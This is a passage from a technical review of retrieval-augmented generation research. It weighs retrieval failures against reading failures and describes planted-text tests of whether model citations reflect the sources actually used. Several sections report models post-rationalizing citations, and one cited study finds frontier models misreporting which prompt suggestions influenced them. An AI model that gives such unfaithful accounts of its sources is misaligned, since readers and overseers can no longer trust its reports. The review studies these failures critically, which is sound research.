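The third term in the formula can determine which model has the higher overall accuracy. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people label 115 pairs of a question and a retrieved text, and 63 of the texts were sufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54 of those 63 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52. But GPT-4o also got 12 of the 52 questions with insufficient texts right, while Claude got 5, so GPT-4o had the higher overall accuracy (56% against 51%) despite slightly lower utilization.

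### Small models with the answer in the prompt

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) provides the most extreme evidence for a reading fault. Pandey first ran each model without passages and called a question "known" if the model answered it correctly and "unknown" if it didn't. For the oracle condition, Pandey searched a sample of 500,000 Wikipedia passages for one containing the words of the reference answer and put it first in the prompt. The sample had such a passage for 756 of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

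Pandey ran this test on four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested a fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, only with ordinary retrieval. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Questions | Passages | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Dense retriever | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown | Oracle | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known | Dense retriever | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
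| Known | Oracle | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The models failed 85% to 100% of the time on questions they could not answer unaided, even when given the oracle passage. With a passage, they also got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly without one. Pandey concludes that poor use of the text, not poor retrieval, limits RAG with models of this size.

However, the oracle is a weak guarantee of the right evidence, because a passage can contain the answer's words without answering the question. The sample covers about 2% of English Wikipedia, chosen by article title, so it would include the article that best answers a given question about 2% of the time. Many facts appear in more than one article, but that seems unlikely to raise the figure to 76%. Most of the oracle passages probably mention the answer in some other context.

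One of Pandey's example failures fits this explanation. Asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3-billion-parameter model replied that it couldn't tell from the text. Pandey counts this as a refusal to use the evidence, but if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber but not the musical, the model was right. Pandey acknowledges that some mentions may be incidental and found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by at most one point. That check helps little if most of the passages mention the answer only incidentally.

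Other tests of the same models support this doubt. In Bala's packing experiment, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 50% exact match on HotpotQA when the retriever had found all the gold documents and the answer was still in the prompt. With Pandey's oracle, the same model scored under 20% over known and unknown questions together. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and Pandey compressed the model to save memory, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

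Exact matching lowers the scores further because it marks "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" wrong when the reference is "Canberra". Counting such answers as correct would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. The way Pandey selected the known questions also explains part of the losses on them. The model had just matched the reference exactly on each one, so any change in wording could only lower the score.

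The comparisons without this selection are more convincing. On 200 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% with no passages and 14.0% with passages from a dense retriever, and the smaller models' scores fell by 1.5 to 11 points. Small models can therefore do worse with retrieval than without it, at least when the retriever is poor. Pandey's dense retriever found a passage containing the answer's words in its top five for only 16% of questions.

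### Long answers from scattered evidence

Larger models can also struggle with evidence they are given if they must combine a lot of it. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tested this with 1,717 tasks based on long conversation histories between a user and an assistant. A typical task asks for a plan or summary that draws on several past sessions. Model judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer that counted as a 10. The model being tested had written this reference from the evidence sessions alone.

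Answers improved as the retriever found more of the evidence sessions. But even when recall was 0.8 or more, average scores ranged from 6.4 on mental wellness to 7.9 on personal finance. A score of 6 or lower means that the answer lost something the user would care about, and 53% of these answers on mental wellness and 29% on document analysis scored that low.

A recall of 0.8 can still leave out one evidence session in five, and Qing and colleagues had kept only tasks whose answers got worse when they removed sessions, so some of these weak answers may be due to missing evidence. A second experiment rules this out by putting every evidence session in the prompt and adding other sessions as distractors. With ten distractors on similar subjects, the strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept 63% of the reference score (on a scale where 1 counts as 0% and 10 as 100%), and a model with 30 billion parameters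 kept 48%. Most of the drop came from the first few distractors.

The size of that drop is uncertain because the score with no distractors was 100% by design. In that condition, a judge lightly reworded the reference answer. All the other answers were newly written from shuffled sessions, and a new answer can differ from the reference without being worse. A run with the evidence sessions shuffled and no distractors would show how much of the drop comes from this difference in how the answers were produced. The comparison between kinds of distractors doesn't have this problem, and similar sessions did more harm than unrelated ones for all three models tested.

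*Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) offers further evidence that models read poorly. It splits questions into parts and reports that in 28.4% of the parts of medical questions, models overrode the retrieved evidence with what they had learned in training. The evidence itself failed in 7.0%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 42.3% and 5.8%.

### Some of the evidence or all of it

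The case for a retrieval fault is strongest for questions that need several facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used 2,255 questions about a collection of 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. For every question, they checked whether the top k passages contained any of the gold facts and whether they contained all of them:

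| Top k passages | At least one gold fact | All gold facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

The "at least one" column is the ordinary hit rate. With ten passages, the retriever found all the evidence for fewer than one question in five, but a developer who looked only at the hit rate would think ten passages were nearly enough.

A wide gap between the columns is normal. Suppose a question needs three facts and the retriever has a 50% chance of finding each, independently of the others. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but its chance of finding all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. As a question needs more facts, the hit rate rises and the chance of finding them all falls.

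Banerjee and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 of the questions to see how well models read. In the oracle condition, each prompt contained every article with a gold fact and 20 other articles. In the RAG condition, it contained the retriever's ten highest-ranked passages. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model also had to cite its evidence.

| Model | Oracle articles | Top ten passages |
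|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% |

With 50 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5 are roughly 74% to 93% and 46% to 72%. In a later run on 200 questions with three open-weight models, the gaps were 13 to 36 points in the same direction.

Banerjee and colleagues make clear that comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The retriever searched all 609 articles, so the irrelevant passages it returned were those most similar to the question. The 20 extra articles in the oracle condition were chosen at random and were probably less distracting. The oracle prompts also contained whole articles instead of fragments. With 200 passages, the retriever found all the gold facts for 90% of the pilot questions, but the models still scored 8 to 12 points lower than in the oracle condition.

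A separate test on scientific papers is better matched, because the retriever searched the same 11 papers that the model received in full in the other condition. On the 38 answerable questions, five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with the full papers than with the best retrieval method, on a scale from 0 to 1. The task and score are different here, so the gaps can't be compared directly, but retrieval still lowered accuracy somewhat when both conditions used the same papers.

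The pilot also shows that accuracy can exceed the all-facts figure. The top ten passages had all the gold facts for only 14 of the 50 questions, yet GPT-5 answered 30 correctly, so it answered at least 16 correctly with incomplete evidence. Of the 50 questions, 37 asked about a comparison or the order of events. Such questions often have only two or three plausible answers, so a model may guess correctly or fill in the missing fact from memory.

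### Coverage in systems that remember conversations

Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven systems that store a user's past conversations and retrieve from them. Some rewrite the conversations as short facts or summaries, while the simplest searches the original text. On the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, coverage ranged from 19% to 45% and utilization from 80% to 90%.

The simplest system had the highest coverage (45%) and a utilization of 84%, so it answered correctly from sufficient text on 38% of questions (0.45 × 0.84). This system has more to gain from better retrieval, since perfect utilization would raise that figure only to 45%, while perfect coverage would raise it to 84% if utilization stayed the same.

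The utilization figures aren't a fair comparison of readers, though, because each system's figure comes from a different set of questions. A system that finds sufficient text for only 19% of questions may find it mainly for easy ones, which would make its utilization look high. Bao and colleagues note this limitation. A model judge also decided which texts were sufficient, so errors in its labels affect both numbers.

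Models have also done well with complete evidence in tests in other settings. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that answers business questions from databases and documents. When the researchers supplied the evidence for every step, the system answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly.

### Correct answers with incomplete citations

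Banerjee and colleagues' title contrasts retrieval with reading, but their citation results give a less favourable view of the models' reading. The prompt told the models to cite every line they based the answer on. In the oracle condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 41 of the 50 questions correctly but cited all the gold facts for only 4 of those. GPT-5 did so for 14 of its 43 correct answers, and Gemini 3 Flash for 14 of 39. The models often cited one fact that a question needed and left out another.

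When a citation is incomplete, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing fact, used the labelled line without listing it, or cited another line that states the same thing. News articles about the same event often repeat each other, and the scoring accepts only the labelled lines. The results show that a correct answer with a real citation often doesn't give the reader enough to check it, but they don't show that the models ignored the evidence they failed to cite.

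Comparing these citation scores with those for RAG is misleading. With four retrieved passages, 34% of GPT-5's answers were correct and fully cited, compared with 28% in the oracle condition. But those four passages contained all the gold facts for only 14% of the questions. The scoring apparently requires citations only for gold facts that reached the prompt, so full citation is easier when the retriever misses a fact.

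### Why the tests disagree

The tests differ in what they guarantee and in which models answer:

| Test | Evidence in the prompt | Answering model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | A passage with the answer's words | Qwen2.5 7B | 15% correct on unknown questions |
| Qing and colleagues | At least 80% of the evidence sessions | Qwen3 235B | 6.4 to 7.9 out of 10 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | All the source articles | GPT-5 | 86% correct, 28% correct and fully cited |
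| Bao and colleagues, MEME benchmark | All the evidence available so far | Three models | 51% to 85% correct |

The MEME test shows most clearly how model and question type interact, because three models received the same evidence. GPT-4o-mini answered 50.5% of questions correctly, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 70.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85.5%. All three scored 97% to 99% when they only had to repeat a fact from the conversation. They scored 2%, 40% and 82% respectively when a change to one fact altered another, such as a move to a new city changing which office a person works in.

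Whether reading is the bottleneck therefore depends on both the model and the question. Almost any current model can copy a date from a clear sentence, so errors on such questions mostly come from retrieval. Reading errors become common when a small model has to combine facts, or when even a large one has to write a long answer from many sources. A better retriever may still help in those cases, but many reading errors will remain.

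The length of the text also matters. With text that a model had classified as sufficient, Gemma 2 27B answered 64% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 23% of MuSiQue questions. Joren and colleagues attribute the difference to HotpotQA's shorter retrieved texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68% on HotpotQA and 83% on MuSiQue, so the two models would have looked almost equally good if compared on HotpotQA alone.

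Retrieving more passages can move errors from one category to the other. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the hit rate kept rising as k increased, while answer quality peaked at a moderate k and then fell. In Banerjee and colleagues' pilot, however, all three models were most accurate with 100 or 200 passages. Those models were probably better at ignoring irrelevant text.

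Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers define recall. Suppose every question asks for the orbital periods of Jupiter's four largest moons, and the retriever always finds three of them. Hit rate is 1.0 and recall is 0.75, but coverage is 0 because the retriever never finds all four. A researcher who treats a high hit rate as successful retrieval would blame the model for every incomplete answer, while one who requires all four periods would blame the retriever.

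Retrieving every answer value may not give a model enough evidence to answer correctly. Bao and colleagues tested questions that required tracking a change through a conversation. Their simplest system retrieved the correct current value for 91% of these questions, but it retrieved the earlier events needed to show that the value was current for only 56%. A model given two addresses without their dates has no basis for choosing the current one, yet recall and a search for the answer's words would both count the retrieval as a success.

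### A judge for sufficient text

Deciding whether a text is sufficient requires a definition that doesn't depend on matching words. Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the story that the "404" web error is named after room 404 in a famous laboratory as an example. If the question is which laboratory, a page explaining what the error means is relevant but insufficient, while a page that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

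This definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a working system can apply it to new questions. Under it, a text can also be sufficient but wrong. If a page names the wrong laboratory, a model that repeats the error has used its evidence properly.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. It broke the question into steps, checked whether the text supported each one and then gave a yes or no. It was right on 93% of the 115 pairs that people had labelled, while checking whether the text contained the reference answer's words was right on 81%. The word check might do much worse on Pandey's passages, since Pandey chose them for containing those words.

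On three datasets, the judge found many texts insufficient, including some that should have been complete. It rejected 55% of the MuSiQue texts, although the dataset supplies 20 passages for each question and Joren and colleagues used only questions marked as answerable. They shortened texts to 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Either the judge was too strict or the passages leave out steps that the dataset's creators assumed. In either case, an oracle test based on a dataset's labels may not guarantee sufficient evidence.

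### Wrong answers and lucky ones

When the text is insufficient, it is usually best for the model to say that it can't answer. Joren and colleagues found that models were less likely to do this when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions when it had no text and 52% when it had some. Five models gave wrong answers for 15% to 40% of the hand-labelled pairs with insufficient text.

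Rashtchian and Juan report a larger effect for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. This result is for a single model, and the first figure covers the whole dataset while the second covers only the questions on which retrieval fell short, which may be harder. A fairer test would compare insufficient text with no text on the same questions.

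The leading models in the study also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the judge had called the text insufficient. Joren and colleagues think that most of these answers came from memory. Some of the others were guesses on yes-or-no questions, which have a 50% chance of being right. In other cases, the text supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the other from memory. The judge also sometimes called a text insufficient when it was sufficient.

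When the evidence was insufficient, the models answered only 8% to 23% of the hand-labelled pairs correctly. Joren and colleagues had chosen these pairs to depend on the text. On ordinary benchmarks, models already know many of the answers, so a system that declined every question with insufficient text would lose many correct answers. They instead combined the judge's verdict with the model's confidence in its own answer. For some models and datasets, this raised accuracy by up to 10% on the questions that the system answered.

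### Detecting a gap before the model answers

Telling a model to decline when the evidence is missing often doesn't work. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave this instruction to 12 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, none of them frontier models. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions when the text was insufficient, and some refused up to 30% when it was sufficient. Chen and colleagues therefore built RINSE, a program that scores the text before the answering model runs.

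Such a program is hard to test fairly, because it may be able to spot insufficient texts from superficial cues. For example, the question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" might come with two passages, one naming the director as Bong Joon-ho and the other giving his year of birth. Deleting the second passage makes the text insufficient, but a program could detect that by counting passages. Chen and colleagues also replaced needed passages with related ones, such as a passage about an award the film won, and they changed the question while keeping the passages the same.

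The choice of replacement question matters a great deal. On one dataset, counting the words that the question and text shared identified the sufficient text in 99% of pairs when the other question was unrelated. When the other question was an unanswerable one that people had written about the same text, this method succeeded in only 57% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from chance.

RINSE adds up three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, the second measures whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and the third comes from a small language model that reads the passages together. Across six datasets, RINSE ranked the sufficient side of a pair higher 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% with Joren and colleagues' instructions, but it could only reply yes or no, and it gave both sides the same label in 26% to 57%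 of pairs. Each tie counted as half a success, so the test favours programs that give graded scores. On pairs of real search results, RINSE's lead was smaller, at 81.3% to 80.0%.

In a practical trial, Chen and colleagues used RINSE to decide whether to run the 12 models. The share of questions answered from insufficient text fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share answered from sufficient text also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. The trial had equal numbers of both kinds of text, so RINSE blocked about 4 answers from sufficient text and 6 from insufficient text per 100 questions. If a retriever supplied sufficient text for 80% of questions, RINSE would block about 6 answers from sufficient text and 2.5 from insufficient text at the same rates.

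## The planted-text test of whether citations show the source used

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, even if the model got the statement from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard, citation faithfulness, which also requires that the retrieved passage had a causal effect on the statement.

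In one example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Passage 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and passage 2 praises Berlin's nightlife.

| How the model arrived at "Berlin" | Passage cited | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read the answer in passage 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It remembered the answer and found that passage 1 agrees | 1 | Yes | No |
| It remembered the answer and found the word "Berlin" in passage 2 | 2 | No | No |

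The last two rows are cases of post-rationalization. The first two rows produce the same text, so a reader can't tell them apart from the answer. For a fact like this one, the difference hardly matters to someone who opens passage 1 and checks. It matters more in medicine or law, where a model that starts from a remembered answer may cite the one passage that agrees with it and ignore several that don't.

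Some authors use "citation faithfulness" to mean correctness. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 on a measure with that name, and interprets this as low reliance on the cited text. But the measure comes from Ragas, so a low score means only that many claims lacked support. This is a reason to suspect that those claims came from the model's memory, but the score doesn't test whether they did.

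### Citation precision and recall

The usual scores for citation correctness come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced a benchmark called ALCE. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text follows from another, compares each sentence with the passages it cites:

- Citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support ÷ all sentences in the answer
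- Citation precision = citations that pass the check below ÷ all citations in the answer

For recall, the NLI model takes all the passages that a sentence cites as one text. For precision, a citation passes if its sentence is fully supported and the citation isn't irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone can't support the sentence but the other cited passages together can.

Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first, "Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, circles the planet in 7.15 days", cites three passages: one that names Ganymede as the largest moon, one that gives its period and one on Callisto's craters. The second, "Callisto takes 16.7 days", cites nothing. Citation recall is 1/2, because only the first sentence has full support. Citation precision is 2/3, because that sentence needs both passages on Ganymede for full support but not the one on craters.

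Citation precision and recall depend on the model's answer, whereas Precision@k and Recall@k count passages in a ranked list and would be the same if the model wrote nothing. If a collection has ten relevant passages and the retriever finds one, Recall@5 is 0.1, but a one-sentence answer that correctly cites that passage has a citation recall and precision of 1. In Gao and colleagues' results on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, retrieval recall was 56.8%, the share of reference answers contained in the top five passages, while ChatGPT's citation recall with five passages was 73.6%. TREC's weighted precision and recall closely resemble the ALCE scores, except that partial support earns half a point.

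One of Gao and colleagues' experiments shows that these scores can't detect post-rationalization. ChatGPT answered the ASQA questions without seeing any passages, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall and precision were both 26.7%, even though the model couldn't have relied on the cited passages. Faithful citations would have scored higher on average, but an unfaithful citation still gets full credit in a support check if the passage happens to support the sentence.

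### Copying the answer's words into another passage

Wallat and colleagues therefore tested citations by changing the prompt. If a citation shows where a statement came from, they reasoned, adding irrelevant text shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, usually about four tokens, to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
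3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in the prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the new answer cites the doctored passage for the same phrase.

For example, one question asks who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then inserted a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" added at the end. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

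Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents, on questions from Natural Questions. They planted phrases in three kinds of passage and discarded every test in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase.

| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Doctored passage cited | Share of reappearances |
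|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's headline claim, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, comes from the middle row, which gives the share of tests in which the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. The test doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. The 57% also excludes the discarded tests. As a share of all 702 tests, the figure is 39%.

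The model could also add the new citation while keeping the old ones. Command R+ cited three passages per statement on average, and in the *Rocky* example it kept both of its original citations. The extra citation to Nixon's speech is plainly wrong, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the other two passages.

A planted phrase can also turn an on-topic passage into real support. Adding "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Apollo Creed comes close to answering the question, whereas adding it to Nixon's speech does not. This may partly explain why the rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant and only 12% for unrelated ones. Wallat and colleagues checked for this by giving the model each cited doctored passage alone. It produced the phrase again in 57 of the 273 cases in the middle row (21%), compared with 111 (41%) when it got the passages it had originally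 cited. They conclude that most doctored passages didn't contain the claim. That is probably right, but the check is weak because the model produced the phrase again less than half the time even when given the original sources.

### The control with nothing planted

A model might have cited the doctored passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this:

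- Corrected rate = share of tests that cite the passage with the words planted − share that cite it without them

They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the doctored passage had to replace the original one. They planted the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters, and counted every test, whether or not those words reappeared.

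One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode summary. The prompt still contained the same five passages, including the one about Ledger, so the retriever's scores would not have changed.

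If the model didn't cite a retrieved passage in its original answer, the control rate for that passage is zero by construction. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model would write the same answer again because it always chose its most likely next token. The planted words must therefore have caused any new citation of the passage.

When the passage comes from an unrelated question, both it and the planted words are new, so Khan and Bhuyan had to measure a control using the passage without those words. In that control, the models cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 tests, or 0.2%.

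The control makes the biggest difference for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 for Io's period and passage 2 for Callisto's, and a researcher copies words from the Io sentence into passage 2. The new answer will probably still cite passage 2 for Callisto. If the scoring counts a citation anywhere in the answer, it credits this citation to the planted words, even though the original answer cited passage 2 without them. The control rate is 100% because the researchers selected only passages that the original answer cited. With the words planted, the rate was 79% to 90%, so the corrected rate is −10 to −21 points. Counting only citations on the sentence that supplied the planted words removes the problem and gives corrected rates of 11% to 20%, though three of the four datasets had too few questions for a reliable estimate.

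### Whether the 57% survives

The 57% was for passages that the model had not cited. If the model gives the same output every time, the control rate for these passages is zero, and the planted words caused all 273 citations. If Command R+ chose its words with some randomness, part of the effect could be chance, and measuring how much would require repeated runs without the planted words. The 100% control rate doesn't undermine the 55% result, because Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the copied phrase.

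So the control gives little reason to doubt that planted words attracted citations in Command R+. But the rate was far lower in the repeat. Using passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, Khan and Bhuyan found these corrected rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Dataset | Citations that moved | Corrected rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
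| QAMPARI (questions with a list of answers) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID (questions about Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth (questions about web text) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

The control can't explain the drop from 57% to 14% on Natural Questions, because it subtracts nothing in this condition. Counting all the tests would explain part of the drop, since that alone lowers the Command R+ figure to 39%. Allowing only one citation per sentence probably explains more, because a model that can cite three passages can add the doctored one without giving up a better source. The models and the choice of planted words also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

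Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, but the three Wikipedia datasets together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Both figures measure the share of citations that planted words could move, which may differ from the share that were unfaithful. A citation may have pointed to the true source until the planted words moved it, and some citations that didn't move may also have been unfaithful.

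### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The agents couldn't search in this test and instead received the same five passages as the original model.

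| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent improved significantly. The only significant difference was for the worse, a rise of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. This is expected from the training, since an agent that cites the wrong passage loses no reward as long as its answer is right.

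The evidence against a smaller improvement is limited. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, but a fall of that size would halve the original model's rate on Natural Questions and cut it by three-quarters on QAMPARI. On RAGTruth, the rate was too low to fall by 7 points. Some individual comparisons are more informative. For ReSearch on HAGRID, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.5, so a reduction of more than about a third is unlikely.

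The test also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas their developers had trained them to search over several turns. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so its rate is based on a different and perhaps easier set of questions. The results don't show how the agents cite when they run their own searches.

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planted-text test to the training reward, so that a model loses points when its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute, because it needs no judge model. However, a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore sentence fragments at the end of a passage, which wouldn't make its other citations more faithful. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a different approach, CRAFT, which rewards correct answers, valid citations and reasoning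 that a judge model rates as faithful to the evidence. The trained 7-billion-parameter model had better faithfulness scores than the original in every setting tested. But these scores, like ALCE's, don't measure whether a passage caused the answer.

### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves to a doctored passage, the planted words must have influenced the model's choice of citation. It doesn't follow that the answer came from memory. In the Heath Ledger example, at least three explanations are possible:

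- The model remembered that Ledger played the Joker and looked for a passage with matching words.
- The model read the answer in the article on Ledger, then chose the citation by matching words and picked the wrong passage.
- The model treated the planted words as evidence. The plot summary is about the Joker, and it now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the".

Only the first is post-rationalization as Wallat and colleagues define it. In the second, the model relied on retrieved text but cited the wrong text. In the third, the model followed its instruction to answer from the passages, though it chose a broken fragment over a clear statement. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation could have moved because the model was obeying the prompt, and they haven't checked by hand how often this happened.

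Research on a model's internals gives some support to the second explanation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on the same question, once with a passage containing the answer and once with an irrelevant passage. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the passage. The values at the point where the model wrote the answer were not among the most influential.

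This suggests that the process that determines whether the model adds a citation is partly separate from the one that produces the answer, so the model could take a fact from one passage and cite another. Strengthening the components that van Dort and Heuss had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers, which also points to separate processes. But their main experiment used simple questions with one passage, so it shows what determines whether a model cites, but not which of five passages it cites.

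To find out whether an answer came from memory, researchers have to change the evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number or date in the passages with a false one. Six models still gave the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, about the same share as for claims that followed the passages. A citation was therefore no evidence that the model had used the retrieved text.

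For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of remembered claims was 8.2%, close to the rates at which its citations moved in the planted-text test. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two tests used different questions and nobody has run both on the same claims. A model can fail either test and pass the other.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an NLI model was no better than chance at distinguishing remembered claims from the rest. The edits had removed the original value from every passage, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage containing the claimed value. A careful support check should have caught these mismatches, so this NLI model was also poor at measuring correctness, at least for numbers and dates. Abbas and colleagues argue that the chance-level result is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees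 with its answer, but that explanation applies to ordinary passages, not to these edited ones.

### Current large models

Neither planted-text experiment included a current frontier model. Related tests in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) suggest that such models can also misreport what influenced them, either by leaving out a real influence or by naming a false one. The tests placed suggestions in prompts and identified the cases in which a suggestion had influenced the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 credited the suggestion in 10% of those cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. GPT-5.5 also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had no influence. The tests used suggestions rather than retrieved passages, so these figures aren't rates of unfaithful citation.

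Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, studied citations directly, using GPT-5.4 as a search agent. They found 113 pairs of web pages in which both pages appeared to support the same fact, and a human reviewer later confirmed 103 of the pairs. For each pair, they rewrote one page either as plain prose or with headings and lists, kept the rest of the search record fixed, and had the model write its answer again. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer, on top of an average of about 2.7. The share of answers that cited the page at all changed by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

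The wording also differed somewhat between the two versions, so the layout may not explain the whole effect. Because both pages in a pair usually supported the fact, the extra citations could all be correct. The experiment shows that how a source is presented affects how often the model cites it, but it doesn't show which page the model relied on.

Selvam and Ghosh also reran 120 prompts without changing anything. In 15% of them, the model switched between citing the page and not citing it. That is about as high as the highest corrected rate that Khan and Bhuyan found for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with passages it had retrieved but not cited. Anyone running a planted-text test on a model like GPT-5.4 therefore can't assume a control rate of zero, even for a passage that the model didn't cite the first time. They would have to run each prompt several times, both with and without the planted words.

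## Removing or altering passages to see whether the answer changes

Planted phrases show what moves a citation, not whether the answer itself depends on a passage. To find that out, researchers remove or alter the passage and run the model again. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, gives the general formula for removal:

- Effect of a passage on a claim = P(claim | passage present) − P(claim | passage removed)

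Removing a passage while keeping the others in the prompt shows whether the model can still answer without it. eRAG instead gives the model one passage at a time, which shows whether that passage is enough by itself.

### Three questions with the same retrieval scores

Suppose a retriever returns five passages for each of three questions. For each question, the first two passages are relevant, and the collection has no other relevant ones. Precision@5 is then 0.40, and Recall@5 and reciprocal rank are both 1.0.

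- The first question is what parking at a company's Leeds office costs and when the car park closes. One passage gives the price, £6, and the other gives the closing time.
- The second question is only what parking costs, and both passages give the price.
- The third question is who discovered Jupiter's four largest moons, and both passages name Galileo.

The table gives the probability that the model makes each claim.

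| Claim | All five passages | Without the first | Without the second | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
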